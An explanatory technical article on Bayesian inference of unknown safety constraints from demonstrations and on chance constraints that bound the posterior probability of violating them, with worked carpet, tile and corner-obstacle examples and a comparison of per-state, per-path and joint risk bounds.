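# Chance constraints over a posterior of inferred safety constraints

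## Unknown safety constraints and the probability of violating them

Robots, vehicles and software agents often have to respect limits that nobody has written down for them. An agent can try to infer such a limit from how people behave, but the evidence usually leaves several candidates, some more probable than others. Under a chance constraint over a posterior, the agent keeps the whole probability distribution over the candidates and accepts a course of action only if the probability of breaking the true constraint is at or below a level that its designers chose. This rule combines Bayesian inference from demonstrations with chance constraints, which operations researchers introduced in the 1950s.

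### Why an agent infers its constraints

Some limits are hard to write down because they change with the circumstances. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car merging onto a highway. The gap it should keep depends on speed, traffic and weather. Drivers can judge the gap without being able to state a formula for it, so inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the limit from recordings of their driving.

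*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the agent earns more reward the faster it gets there. In the real world a lion sits on the lower, quicker bridge, but the agent's training simulator has no lion. An agent trained on the reward alone therefore takes the lower bridge, and the lion eats it. If the agent had watched an expert take the slower upper bridge, it could have concluded from the reward the expert gave up that the lower bridge should be avoided, even without knowing why.

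That evidence is weak, because the expert's detour would look the same if the lion occupied only half the bridge, or if the far bank were dangerous as well. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and draw three forbidden regions that all fit one demonstrated path. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) write in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* that the set of constraints that explain a demonstration is often infinite. Demonstrations show permitted behaviour but give little information about places where nobody went, which may be forbidden or just out of the way.

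In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) used a six-by-six grid with forbidden water tiles and generated ten paths from a simulated expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. Their algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless dry tiles because neither expert had stepped on them. Forbidding an unvisited tile removes alternative paths, which makes the demonstrated paths at least slightly more probable under the model. A method that looks only for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable can therefore end up forbidding every unvisited tile, so designers have to add a penalty or a stopping rule to prevent this.

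Data on unsafe behaviour would help, but collecting it requires unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by computing paths close to the demonstrated ones that would have earned more reward. They treat the better paths that the expert didn't take as synthetic examples of violations. Where no better path was available, the expert's absence provides no information about the constraints.

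### Hypotheses, prior and posterior

A constraint hypothesis $\theta$ is one candidate for the true safety constraint, and $S(\theta)$ is the set of states it permits, in the notation of Chou and colleagues. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the cell where a robot stands on a grid. A hypothesis can be a simple rule, such as "the carpet is forbidden and everything else is allowed". It can also be a list of forbidden cells, and a grid of 36 cells allows $2^{36}$ such lists, about 69 billion. In continuous spaces, a hypothesis can be a function. For example, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) represents the unknown constraint by a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions.

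Before seeing any evidence the agent assigns each hypothesis a prior probability $P(\theta)$. The likelihood $P(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the demonstrations $D$ would have come out as they did if $\theta$ were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(D \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. For a continuous family of hypotheses an integral replaces the sum.

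The likelihood requires a model of how demonstrators choose. The usual one in Bayesian constraint inference, which Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, took over from earlier work on inferring rewards, assumes a noisily rational demonstrator. Such a person mostly picks good actions, sometimes picks worse ones, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The standard form is the Boltzmann distribution:

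$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\{Q_\theta(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q_\theta(s,a')/\lambda\}}$$

$Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing sensibly, if $\theta$ is the constraint in force. The number $\lambda$ describes how noisy the demonstrator's choices are. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) applies the same formula to unknown rewards and shows that the demonstrator always takes the best action as $\lambda$ approaches zero and chooses uniformly at random as $\lambda$ grows without bound. Multiplying the formula over all the recorded steps gives the likelihood of the demonstrations, apart from the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Those probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancel, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement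 Learning* (2026) notes for unknown rewards.

A strict hypothesis gives a forbidden action probability zero, so a single demonstration across the carpet would permanently rule out "the carpet is forbidden". Papadimitriou and colleagues instead attach a penalty to violations and infer its size together with the constraint. A stray step onto the carpet then makes the hypothesis less likely without ruling it out, which suits demonstrators who make mistakes. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) extends this approach to feedback in which people sort demonstrations into better and worse groups. An exponential formula of the same kind gives the probability that they prefer one demonstration to another.

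### One update, worked through

Suppose a household robot's prior odds that the carpet is forbidden are 1 to 76, a probability of about 1.3%. It watches a person walk from the door to the window. One route crosses the carpet and the other goes around it, and the two are otherwise equally good. Under the Boltzmann model, the person takes each route with probability one half if the carpet is permitted, and goes around with probability one if it is strictly forbidden. The person is therefore twice as likely to walk around if the carpet is forbidden.

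In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. The first demonstration turns odds of 1 to 76 into 2 to 76, or 1 to 38. A second person also walks around the carpet. The model assumes the two choices are independent given the constraint, so the odds double again to 4 to 76, or 1 to 19, which is a posterior probability of 5%.

The factor was two because the routes were equally good. If the route over the carpet earns $\Delta$ more reward than the way around, avoiding the carpet is $1 + \exp(\Delta/\lambda)$ times as likely if it is forbidden as if it is allowed. When the carpet is a valuable shortcut, with $\Delta/\lambda = 3$, the factor is about 21, and two people walking around it raise the probability that it is forbidden from 1.3% to 85%. When crossing it is a detour, with $\Delta/\lambda = -3$, the factor is about 1.05, and two demonstrations raise the probability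 only from 1.3% to 1.4%. A posterior can therefore leave open whether an unvisited place is forbidden, whereas the algorithm of Shah and colleagues marked it as forbidden. These figures depend on the model of the demonstrator being roughly right.

### What the most probable constraint leaves out

Many methods do not keep the posterior over constraints. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) look for the constraints that most increase the likelihood of the demonstrations, and Anwar et al. and Shah et al. build on that approach. Papadimitriou and Brown compute a posterior by drawing a long series of random samples from it, but their algorithm returns only the most probable constraint.

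In the carpet example, the most probable hypothesis, at 95%, is that the carpet is permitted. A planner that receives only this hypothesis will cross the carpet freely, and it would do the same whether the probability that the carpet is forbidden were 0.1% or 49%. Discarding the probabilities can also change which action looks best. Suppose exactly one of three corridors is forbidden, and the posterior gives 40% to the left one, 35% to the middle and 25% to the right. A robot that keeps only the top hypothesis avoids the left corridor and treats the other two as equally safe. If the middle corridor is shorter than the right one, the robot takes it at a 35% risk of violation, although the right one has a risk of only 25%.

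*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) considers decisions that satisfy a constraint at the posterior mean of its unknown parameters. Checking the constraint only at the mean takes little computation, but it does not control the probability of violation under the full posterior. For example, if a wall could be in any of several positions, a path that clears the average position may still hit the wall in most of them.

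### The chance constraint

At the other extreme, the agent could obey every hypothesis that the demonstrations leave possible. Chou and colleagues discuss earlier planners that did so and explain that this rarely works because the region that all the hypotheses permit can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces. A robot arm in a cluttered home may have no path that every remaining hypothesis allows. The agent then has to accept some probability of violation, and someone has to choose how much.

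A chance constraint requires the probability of violating a constraint to be at most a chosen level. Charnes and Cooper introduced the idea in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) for planning over time under uncertainty, with an industrial example. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) describes it as allowing violations "up to specified probability limits".

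For an agent with a posterior over constraints, the uncertain quantity is the constraint itself. Let $x$ be what the agent proposes to do, and suppose for now that its outcome is certain. The basic requirement is

$$P(x \text{ violates the true constraint} \mid D) = \sum_{\theta \,:\, x \text{ leaves } S(\theta)} P(\theta \mid D) \;\le\; \delta$$

The sum is the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that $x$ would violate. The risk level $\delta$ is the largest total that the designers will tolerate. Chou and colleagues impose the equivalent condition that a plan be safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

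After its two demonstrations, the household robot is narrowly allowed to cross the carpet if $\delta$ is 5%, but not if $\delta$ is 1%. If $\delta$ is 2%, crossing is acceptable under the prior, which puts the probability of a violation at 1.3%, but not after the first demonstration, which raises it to 2.6%. The formula doesn't determine which level is right or account for how bad a violation would be, so the designers have to consider severity when they set $\delta$.

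### Uncertainty about the constraint and randomness in the world

The probability in that formula measures epistemic uncertainty, meaning the agent's uncertainty about a fixed fact. The carpet is either forbidden or not, and the 5% describes the agent's evidence. Stochastic dynamics are different because they involve randomness in where an action leads, drawn anew at each step. A robot may be certain that it must not cross a painted line and still cross it because a wheel slips on a wet floor.

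Both kinds can appear in a chance constraint, and they look much the same in the notation. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also requires that a violation be improbable, but the designers supply the safety costs and the budget for them, and the probability is over random events after the agent starts to act. A 5% bound in that setting therefore means something different from a 5% bound on the carpet.

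Evidence about the rule can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it would not make the floor less slippery. Further demonstrations would shift the 5%, and a plain answer from the carpet's owner would remove the uncertainty about the rule.

The two cases also differ when the robot repeats the action. If it crosses the carpet ten times without learning anything on the way, the probability that it ever violates the constraint is still 5%, because the carpet's status is the same at every crossing. If it passes the painted line ten times, with an independent 5% chance of slipping over it each time, the probability of at least one violation is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40%. An agent that treated the carpet like the wet floor would therefore overstate its probability of ever violating the constraint eightfold. The expected number of violations is one half in both cases, but on the carpet the robot commits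 either ten violations, with probability 5%, or none.

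## Violation at one state, along one path, and under a policy

An agent can propose a single step, a whole path, or a policy whose outcome depends partly on chance. Each has its own probability of violating the true constraint. A plan can satisfy a 5% limit on one of these probabilities even when another is 50%.

### Three probabilities

The per-state violation probability of a state $s$ is the posterior probability that $s$ is forbidden:

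$$p(s) = P(s \notin S(\theta) \mid D) = \sum_{\theta \,:\, s \notin S(\theta)} P(\theta \mid D)$$

Only $\theta$ is uncertain here. The number doesn't depend on how the agent reached the state or where it goes next.

A path $\tau = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$ is a fixed list of states. Its per-trajectory violation probability is the posterior probability that at least one of them is forbidden:

$$p(\tau) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid D)\;\mathbf{1}[\text{some } s_t \notin S(\theta)]$$

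The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Again, only $\theta$ is uncertain. The formula counts a hypothesis once if it forbids any state on the path, however many it forbids.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Where a robot can slip, a policy doesn't determine the path, only how probable each path is. If $\theta$ is the true hypothesis, the policy violates it with probability $V(\theta)$, taken over the dynamics alone. The joint violation probability averages $V(\theta)$ over the posterior:

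$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid D)\,V(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P_\pi(\tau)\,p(\tau)$$

The second form sums in the other order, weighting each path's violation probability by the probability $P_\pi(\tau)$ that the policy produces that path. The two forms agree only if the true constraint does not influence the agent's motion. If somebody shouts when the robot steps on a forbidden carpet and the robot then turns back, the probability of each path depends on $\theta$, and only the first form holds.

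| Quantity | What is fixed | What is uncertain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-state, $p(s)$ | One state | $\theta$ | Probability that this state is forbidden |
| Per-trajectory, $p(\tau)$ | One path | $\theta$ | Probability that at least one state on the path is forbidden |
| Joint, $J(\pi)$ | A policy and a horizon | $\theta$ and the dynamics | Probability that the agent enters a forbidden state at any time in the horizon |
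| Expected number of violations | A path or a policy | $\theta$, and for a policy also the dynamics | Average number of time steps spent in forbidden states |

If the dynamics are deterministic, the policy produces a single path and $J(\pi)$ equals $p(\tau)$. For a path with only one state, $p(\tau)$ equals $p(s)$. If the posterior puts all its probability on one hypothesis, $J(\pi)$ is the usual violation probability in control theory, where engineers know the constraint and only the motion is random.

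### Different uses of "joint"

Papers on chance constraints use the word "joint" for different things. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, use it for a single constraint that must hold at all the time steps of a run. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses it for several constraints at one time step, where the vehicle must be inside a region with flat sides and outside every obstacle. Modares (2022), in *Data-driven Safe Control of Uncertain Linear Systems Under Aleatory Uncertainty*, also uses it for several inequalities on one state, and sets the safety requirement for each time separately. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) uses it for several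 constraints over the whole horizon, and bounds the probability that any limit on the state or control input is violated at any time in it.

A reader who confuses these meanings can badly misjudge the risk. A 1% bound on violating any constraint at a single step, repeated over a hundred steps, allows near-certain violation somewhere in the run, while a 1% bound over all steps together limits the probability for the whole run to 1%. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) call constraints on the entire path "mission-wide" and constraints on only the next state "stagewise". The joint violation probability $J(\pi)$ is mission-wide and covers every constraint that $\theta$ contains. It also combines uncertainty from the posterior and the dynamics.

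### Ten cells at 5% each

Suppose a path crosses ten cells, each with a per-state violation probability of 0.05. The probability of a violation somewhere along the path depends on which cells are unsafe under the same hypotheses.

If all ten cells belong to the carpet, one rule covers them, so either all are forbidden or none is. The probability that the path violates a constraint is then 0.05.

If the cells lie in ten different rooms, and each room's occupant has decided independently whether robots may enter, the robot avoids a violation only if all ten allow it in. The probability of a violation along the path is therefore $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 0.40, the same as for ten passes along the wet painted line.

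Suppose a floor has twenty tiles, exactly one of them is cracked, and a robot must not step on it. With no evidence about which tile is cracked, each has a probability of 1/20, or 0.05, of being the cracked one. A path over ten of the tiles crosses the cracked one with probability 0.50.

A robot that stored only the per-state values would have the same ten numbers in all three cases, so it could not tell from them whether its path carried a 5% or a 50% risk.

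### The lowest and highest possible path probability

The per-state values do set limits on the path value. Whenever a particular state on the path is forbidden, the path contains a forbidden state, so the path probability is at least as large as the largest per-state value. For the upper limit, compare the indicator for the whole path with the sum of the indicators for its states. If no state is forbidden, both are zero. If one or more are forbidden, the path's indicator is one and the sum is at least one. The path's indicator therefore never exceeds the sum, and averaging both over the posterior gives Boole's inequality, also called the union bound. Together the two limits are:

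$$\max_t\, p(s_t) \;\le\; p(\tau) \;\le\; \min\Big\{1,\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t)\Big\}$$

In the ten-cell example, the limits are 0.05 and 0.50. The carpet reaches the lower limit and the cracked tile reaches the upper, so no general formula based on the per-state values alone can give tighter limits. Assuming independence gives a value between the two, so it is not the worst case.

The shape of the hypotheses partly determines where an inferred constraint falls between the limits. If each hypothesis forbids a whole region, such as a box or a carpet, neighbouring cells tend to be forbidden together, which keeps the path value near the lower limit. Evidence from detours can push it towards the upper limit. For example, suppose each of the ten cells in a shortcut is independently forbidden with a prior probability of 1%, so the probability that at least one is forbidden is 9.6%. A person then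 walks around the shortcut, which is valuable enough that the Boltzmann model makes this detour 21 times as likely if any cell is forbidden as if none is, as in the carpet example with $\Delta/\lambda = 3$. The posterior probability that the shortcut contains a forbidden cell rises to 69%, but the probability for each individual cell rises only to 7.2%, because the detour gives no information about which cell the person was avoiding.

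All ten cells would meet a limit of 10% per cell, and the robot would take a route with a 69% chance of violating the constraint. The per-state probabilities sum to 72%, so the upper bound from Boole's inequality is close to the true value in this case.

### The expected number of violations

Boole's upper limit is also the expected number of violations along the path. Let $N$ be the number of time steps at which the agent is in a forbidden state. Averages add up whether or not the events are independent, so for a fixed path

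$$E[N \mid D] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t)$$

This is a count, and it can exceed one. It equals the probability of at least one violation multiplied by the average number of violations in the cases where there are any. Dividing by that average number gives the path probability:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{E[N \mid D]}{E[N \mid N \ge 1, D]}$$

| Case | Expected number | Average number when there are any | Path probability |
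|---|---|---|---|
| One carpet | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Ten independent rooms | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| One cracked tile among twenty | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

Boole's inequality is loose when violations come in clusters, because it counts every member of the cluster.

Much of safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error under safety limits, constrains an expected total instead of a probability. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven formulations and list a limit on expected cumulative safety cost among the most popular. They also use Boole's inequality to prove that limiting the expected number of visits to unsafe states is a conservative substitute for limiting the probability of ever visiting one. If the expected number is at most 0.05, so is the probability.

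Peng and colleagues view expected-value constraints less favourably, putting the resulting probability of violation at roughly 50%. The two assessments concern different kinds of cost. Suppose a designer requires a car's average distance from the next car to equal the minimum safe distance. If the distance varies symmetrically around its average, the car will be too close about half the time. This problem does not arise when the constraint limits the expected number of violations to a budget far below one.

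The proof by Wachi and colleagues also requires that late violations count as much as early ones. Many learning algorithms discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a violation at step 30 counts as only $0.9^{30}$, about 0.04, so a policy certain to commit that single violation would satisfy a discounted budget of 0.05.

The probability of ever violating a constraint doesn't distinguish a run with ten violations from a run with one. As a result, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, minimising average cost over all runs, safe and unsafe, can lead to violations because some unsafe runs have a low cost. For example, a crashed quadcopter stops using battery power. They instead minimise the expected cost of the safe runs only.

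### What a per-state limit promises

Suppose a designer requires $p(s_t) \le \delta$ at each of $T$ steps. By the limits above, the expected share of steps spent in violation is then at most $\delta$, but the path probability is only guaranteed to be at most $T\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the path probability can be as high as 0.50 over ten steps, and from twenty steps on the bound no longer rules out any value.

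A designer who wants the probability of a violation along a path to be at most $\delta$ can require at most $\delta/T$ at each of its $T$ steps, which is 0.005 for ten steps and $\delta = 0.05$. By Boole's inequality, this always suffices, but it can be much stricter than necessary when the same hypotheses forbid many of the cells at once. The robot would have to avoid a carpet with a 5% probability of being forbidden, although crossing all ten of its cells carries exactly the 5% risk that the designer accepts. If the ten cells had independent rules instead, the per-cell limit could rise only from 0.0050 to 0.0051.

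### How control theory met the same gap

Operations researchers ran into this problem within a few years of Charnes and Cooper's first paper. In a factory plan with several uncertain limits, a planner can set a permitted violation probability for each limit or one for the whole set. Miller and Wagner (1965) studied the second option in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*. In one of their models, the right-hand sides of the inequalities are random. This model is closer to an inferred safety constraint because the limits themselves are uncertain.

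Problems with a joint constraint were hard to solve computationally because most methods for nonlinear problems required concave constraints, and the joint constraint was not concave for many common probability distributions. Miller and Wagner showed that taking logarithms makes it concave for an important class of problems. If the random limits are independent, the probability of satisfying all of them is a product, and its logarithm is a sum with one term for each limit. *A Class of Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Programming Models with Joint Constraints* later extended this result to a class of nonlinear models with independent limits. In Miller and Wagner's other model, where the coefficients of the decision variables follow a multivariate normal distribution, the joint constraint is not concave.

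Hillier (1966), in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, kept a separate limit for each constraint. He conceded in a footnote that a single probability for all of them may be more suitable when the constraints depend strongly on one another, though it is harder to work with. The separate values in the ten-cell example also leave out the dependence between cells.

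The same problem arises in robotics, with time steps in place of factory constraints. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, describe the usual practice as "pointwise" chance constraints, which limit the probability of violating each constraint at each time step. They object that this does not ensure safety over the whole run, particularly when the task's duration is not known in advance. They write that an earlier version of their method lacked sufficient safety guarantees because it used pointwise constraints.

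Their robots face an unknown that stays fixed for a whole run, such as the mass of a payload. A payload that is heavier than expected at the first step is still heavier at the last, so errors at different steps are correlated. Lew and colleagues criticise a later method for losing this correlation by replacing the fixed unknown with a randomly drifting one. An unknown safety constraint also stays fixed for a whole run.

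Lew and colleagues construct a set of parameter values that contains the true ones with high probability throughout the run, then plan a motion that is safe for every value in the set, rather than dividing the risk among the steps. The same reasoning works for a posterior over constraints. If a set of hypotheses has a total posterior probability of at least $1-\delta$, and a path obeys all of them, the probability of a violation anywhere along the path is at most $\delta$, however long the path is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and there may be no useful path that satisfies it.

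For random disturbances, Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, also reject limits at single time points. They shrink the safe region by a margin chosen so that, with probability $1-\delta$, the real motion stays within that distance of the planned motion for the whole run. When disturbances die out, the margin grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the run's length, so protecting the whole run can require little extra room, at least under their assumptions about the noise.

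Boole's inequality is still the standard way to bound the probability of a violation over a whole run. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) describes its joint constraints as intractable in general and uses the inequality to replace them with individual ones. Cordiano and colleagues avoid the resulting overcount by adding up, over all time steps, the probability that the first violation happens at that step. A run can have only one first violation, so the sum is exactly the probability of at least one violation. For the carpet, the first cell contributes 0.05 and the other nine contribute zero. For the cracked tile, each of the ten terms is 0.05. For the ten rooms, the terms shrink by 5% each time, from 0.05 to 0.0475 and so on, and add up to 0.40.

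Modares bounds the probability of staying safe over a whole run by multiplying the per-step bounds. If the system stays safe at each step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, given that it was safe before, it stays safe for $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Modares notes that the risk can become unacceptable for large $t$ and relies on the planning horizon being finite. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about 60% after ten steps and 0.6% after a hundred.

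That calculation needs the probability that each step is safe given that all earlier steps were safe. When the rule is unknown but fixed, this can differ from the per-state probability. If the first carpet cell is permitted, so are the others, and the remaining risk is zero. If the first tile is sound, the crack must be in one of the other nineteen, so the risk at the next tile rises from 1/20 to 1/19, and after nine sound tiles it is 1/11.

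### The case for per-state limits

Despite these objections, many designers limit the probability at each step for practical reasons. A robot can compute $p(s)$ once for every cell, delete the cells above the limit and run an ordinary shortest-path search on the rest. It can apply the limit without a record of its past states or a prediction of its future ones. An AI agent that screens its actions one at a time against a threshold for harm has the same advantage.

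A path probability is harder to use in a search because it is not a sum of separate values for each cell. How much a cell changes the probability depends on which hypotheses the path has already violated. After the first carpet cell, the other nine add nothing. For some posteriors, even one path is laborious to evaluate. With a Gaussian process, for example, the path probability is an integral over a multivariate normal distribution. Wachi and colleagues find joint chance constraints "quite challenging to directly solve" and judge constraints on single steps easier to handle than cumulative ones, both in theory and in practice.

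*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that limits on single steps can work. Its controller for robots and drones allows a 5% failure probability at each step. Its theorem guarantees that, as a run gets longer, the share of steps at which the true safety value falls within the predicted interval approaches at least 95%. The theorem does not establish how the misses are spread or whether a given run contains one. Yet in simulated navigation around an obstacle, with 100 runs for each of three kinds of noise, both a mobile robot and a quadrotor finished every run safely. A controller that ignored the noise never succeeded with the mobile robot and succeeded in 40 to 45% of the quadrotor's runs.

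One likely reason is that the controller also keeps a margin from the obstacle, so a missed interval need not cause a collision. The tests support this controller in these settings, but they do not make the per-step limit a guarantee for the whole run. A hundred runs without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

*Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (Santra, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of an unknown constraint. It checks a fixed plan against limits that depend on an unknown parameter, which is drawn once and then stays the same. The example is a crystallisation process with uncertain growth rates and two quality limits, checked at 301 points in time. Each limit may be violated with probability up to 10% at each point, and the paper states that this is not a joint guarantee.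 Boole's inequality bounds the probability of any violation during the run by the sum of these 602 allowances, which is 60.2. Since a probability can't exceed one, the bound for the whole run is one.

They work this way for speed. Direct simulation took about seven seconds, while their method took less than a fifth of a millisecond. But the speedup comes from replacing the slow simulator with a fast approximation, which could be used equally well for a whole-run check. For each sampled parameter value, the program already computes how far the plan is from each limit at each time. Counting the samples in which any of the 602 values indicates a violation would estimate the whole-run probability directly, with almost no extra computation.

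Per-state limits can also rank routes incorrectly. Suppose one route crosses ten carpet cells, all covered by a single rule that has a 5% probability of forbidding them, and another crosses three rooms with independent rules, each room having a 4% probability of being forbidden. A per-state limit of 4.5% rejects the carpet route and accepts the route through the rooms, even though the probability of violation is 5% for the carpet route and 11.5% for the other.

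For a fixed path, a designer can combine the two approaches by first deleting every cell with $p(s) > \delta$ and then checking the whole-path probability of the routes that remain. The deletion makes the search smaller and loses no acceptable path, because a path's violation probability is at least the largest per-state value along it. With random dynamics, the deletion can be too strict. If a policy has a 1% chance of sliding onto a cell with a 20% probability of being forbidden, that cell adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the policy's joint violation probability. A designer with a 5% limit may reasonably accept that added risk.

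## Computing the violation probability of a planned path

If a robot's motion is known and deterministic, only the constraint is uncertain, and the task is to compute the per-trajectory violation probability $p(\tau)$. If there are only a few hypotheses about the constraint, a program can check each one and add up the probabilities of those the path violates. If an obstacle's edges could lie anywhere within a range, there are infinitely many hypotheses, and the sum becomes an integral over a region that may be high-dimensional and irregularly shaped.

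Two papers make this integral manageable by restricting the form of the posterior. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) represent obstacles as unions of boxes and measure the volume of the hypotheses that a path satisfies. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) represents the constraint as a Gaussian process, so the path probability becomes an integral of a normal distribution. Both methods take their evidence from the points where a demonstrated path touches a constraint boundary.

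### What an efficient path reveals

A path that a demonstrator has made as short as possible behaves much like a string pulled tight between two pins. The string bends only where an object pushes on it, at right angles to the object's surface. If the path bends where there is no known obstacle, and the robot's limited steering doesn't explain the bend, an unknown constraint must be causing it.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this idea to other costs and constraints. Under mild technical assumptions, they hold for every locally optimal path, meaning one that no small change can improve. Each constraint gets a number called a multiplier, which measures how hard it pushes on the path. There are four conditions:

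- The path obeys every constraint, known or unknown.
- An inequality constraint can push the path away from its forbidden side but can't pull the path towards it, so its multiplier is never negative.
- An inequality constraint pushes only where the path touches its limit. Everywhere else its multiplier is zero.
- The pushes from all the constraints exactly cancel the pull of the cost.

The last condition, called stationarity, is an equation between gradients:

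$$\nabla c(\tau) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla g_i(\tau) + \sum_j \nu_j \nabla h_j(\tau) = 0$$

Here $c$ is the cost, such as path length. The inequality constraints $g_i \le 0$ include the unknown one, and the equality constraints $h_j = 0$ include the robot's equations of motion. The multipliers are $\lambda_i$ and $\nu_j$. For simplicity, $\tau$ includes the control inputs as well as the states.

Constraint inference reverses route planning by starting with the path and searching for a constraint $\theta$ and a set of multipliers that together satisfy the conditions. In one example by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, a single demonstration reveals the left, right and bottom edges of a box-shaped obstacle. The top edge could be at any of a range of heights, because the demonstrator never came near it.

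### Finding every constraint that fits

Solving the KKT conditions once gives one constraint that explains the demonstrations, but a posterior must cover all such constraints. Chou, Ozay and Berenson therefore search the space of hypotheses, where each point represents a complete obstacle and each coordinate gives the position of one of its edges. Their program finds the largest box in which every hypothesis satisfies the conditions, records it, excludes it from the search, and repeats until no consistent hypothesis remains.

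They prove that the recorded boxes cover the entire consistent set if the search ends, and that the search ends after finitely many rounds if the forbidden region is a union of boxes. In that case, each edge of the region enters the conditions separately. Depending on which demonstrated points touch an edge, either one of those points fixes its position or the position can vary over an interval. Combining the intervals for all the edges gives boxes. If the forbidden region has slanted or curved sides, the consistent set is harder to describe, and they fill it with more flexible shapes. This took 30 minutes in one small example with a curved obstacle.

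### A likelihood of zero or one

To turn the consistent set into a posterior, they assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every hypothesis for which it is locally optimal, and impossible under all others:

$$P(D \mid \theta) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D \text{ satisfies the KKT conditions under } \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Bayes' rule then deletes the inconsistent hypotheses and rescales the rest. If the prior is uniform, the posterior is uniform on the consistent set $F$. The probability that a path is safe is therefore a ratio of volumes:

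$$1 - p(\tau) = \frac{\text{volume of the hypotheses in } F \text{ that } \tau \text{ satisfies}}{\text{volume of } F}$$

The all-or-nothing likelihood can lead to a very different conclusion from the Boltzmann model. Suppose furniture separates the two routes in the carpet example, so that no small change to the way around leads onto the carpet. The way around is locally optimal whether or not the carpet is forbidden, so the likelihood is the same for both hypotheses. The probability that the carpet is forbidden therefore stays at 1.3% however many people walk around it, whereas two people raised it to 5% under the Boltzmann model.

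Now suppose the person walks right along the edge of the carpet, even though stepping onto it would shorten the walk. That path wouldn't be locally optimal if the carpet were permitted, so a single demonstration raises the probability that the carpet is forbidden to 100%. Real demonstrators are less precise, and Chou, Ozay and Berenson replace most of the exact conditions with penalties when demonstrations are only approximately optimal.

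Even when the posterior over hypotheses is uniform, some places can be more likely to be forbidden than others. If an obstacle stands on the floor and its top is equally likely to be at any height from 1 to 5 metres, a point directly above its base is forbidden with probability 75% at 2 metres and 25% at 4 metres.

### Adding up boxes

Suppose an obstacle fills the corner of a room, extending a distance $r$ along one wall and $t$ along the other. After the demonstrations, $r$ and $t$ are still uncertain, with independent uniform distributions between 0 and 1 metre, so the hypotheses $(r, t)$ fill a square with an area of 1. A small robot plans to cut across the corner along a straight line on which its distances from the two walls add up to 1.5 metres.

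The robot hits the obstacle if the obstacle's outer corner lies beyond the line, which happens when $r + t > 1.5$. The hypotheses that satisfy this inequality form a triangle with two sides of length 0.5 and an area of 0.125, so the path's violation probability is 12.5% and its safety probability is 87.5%.

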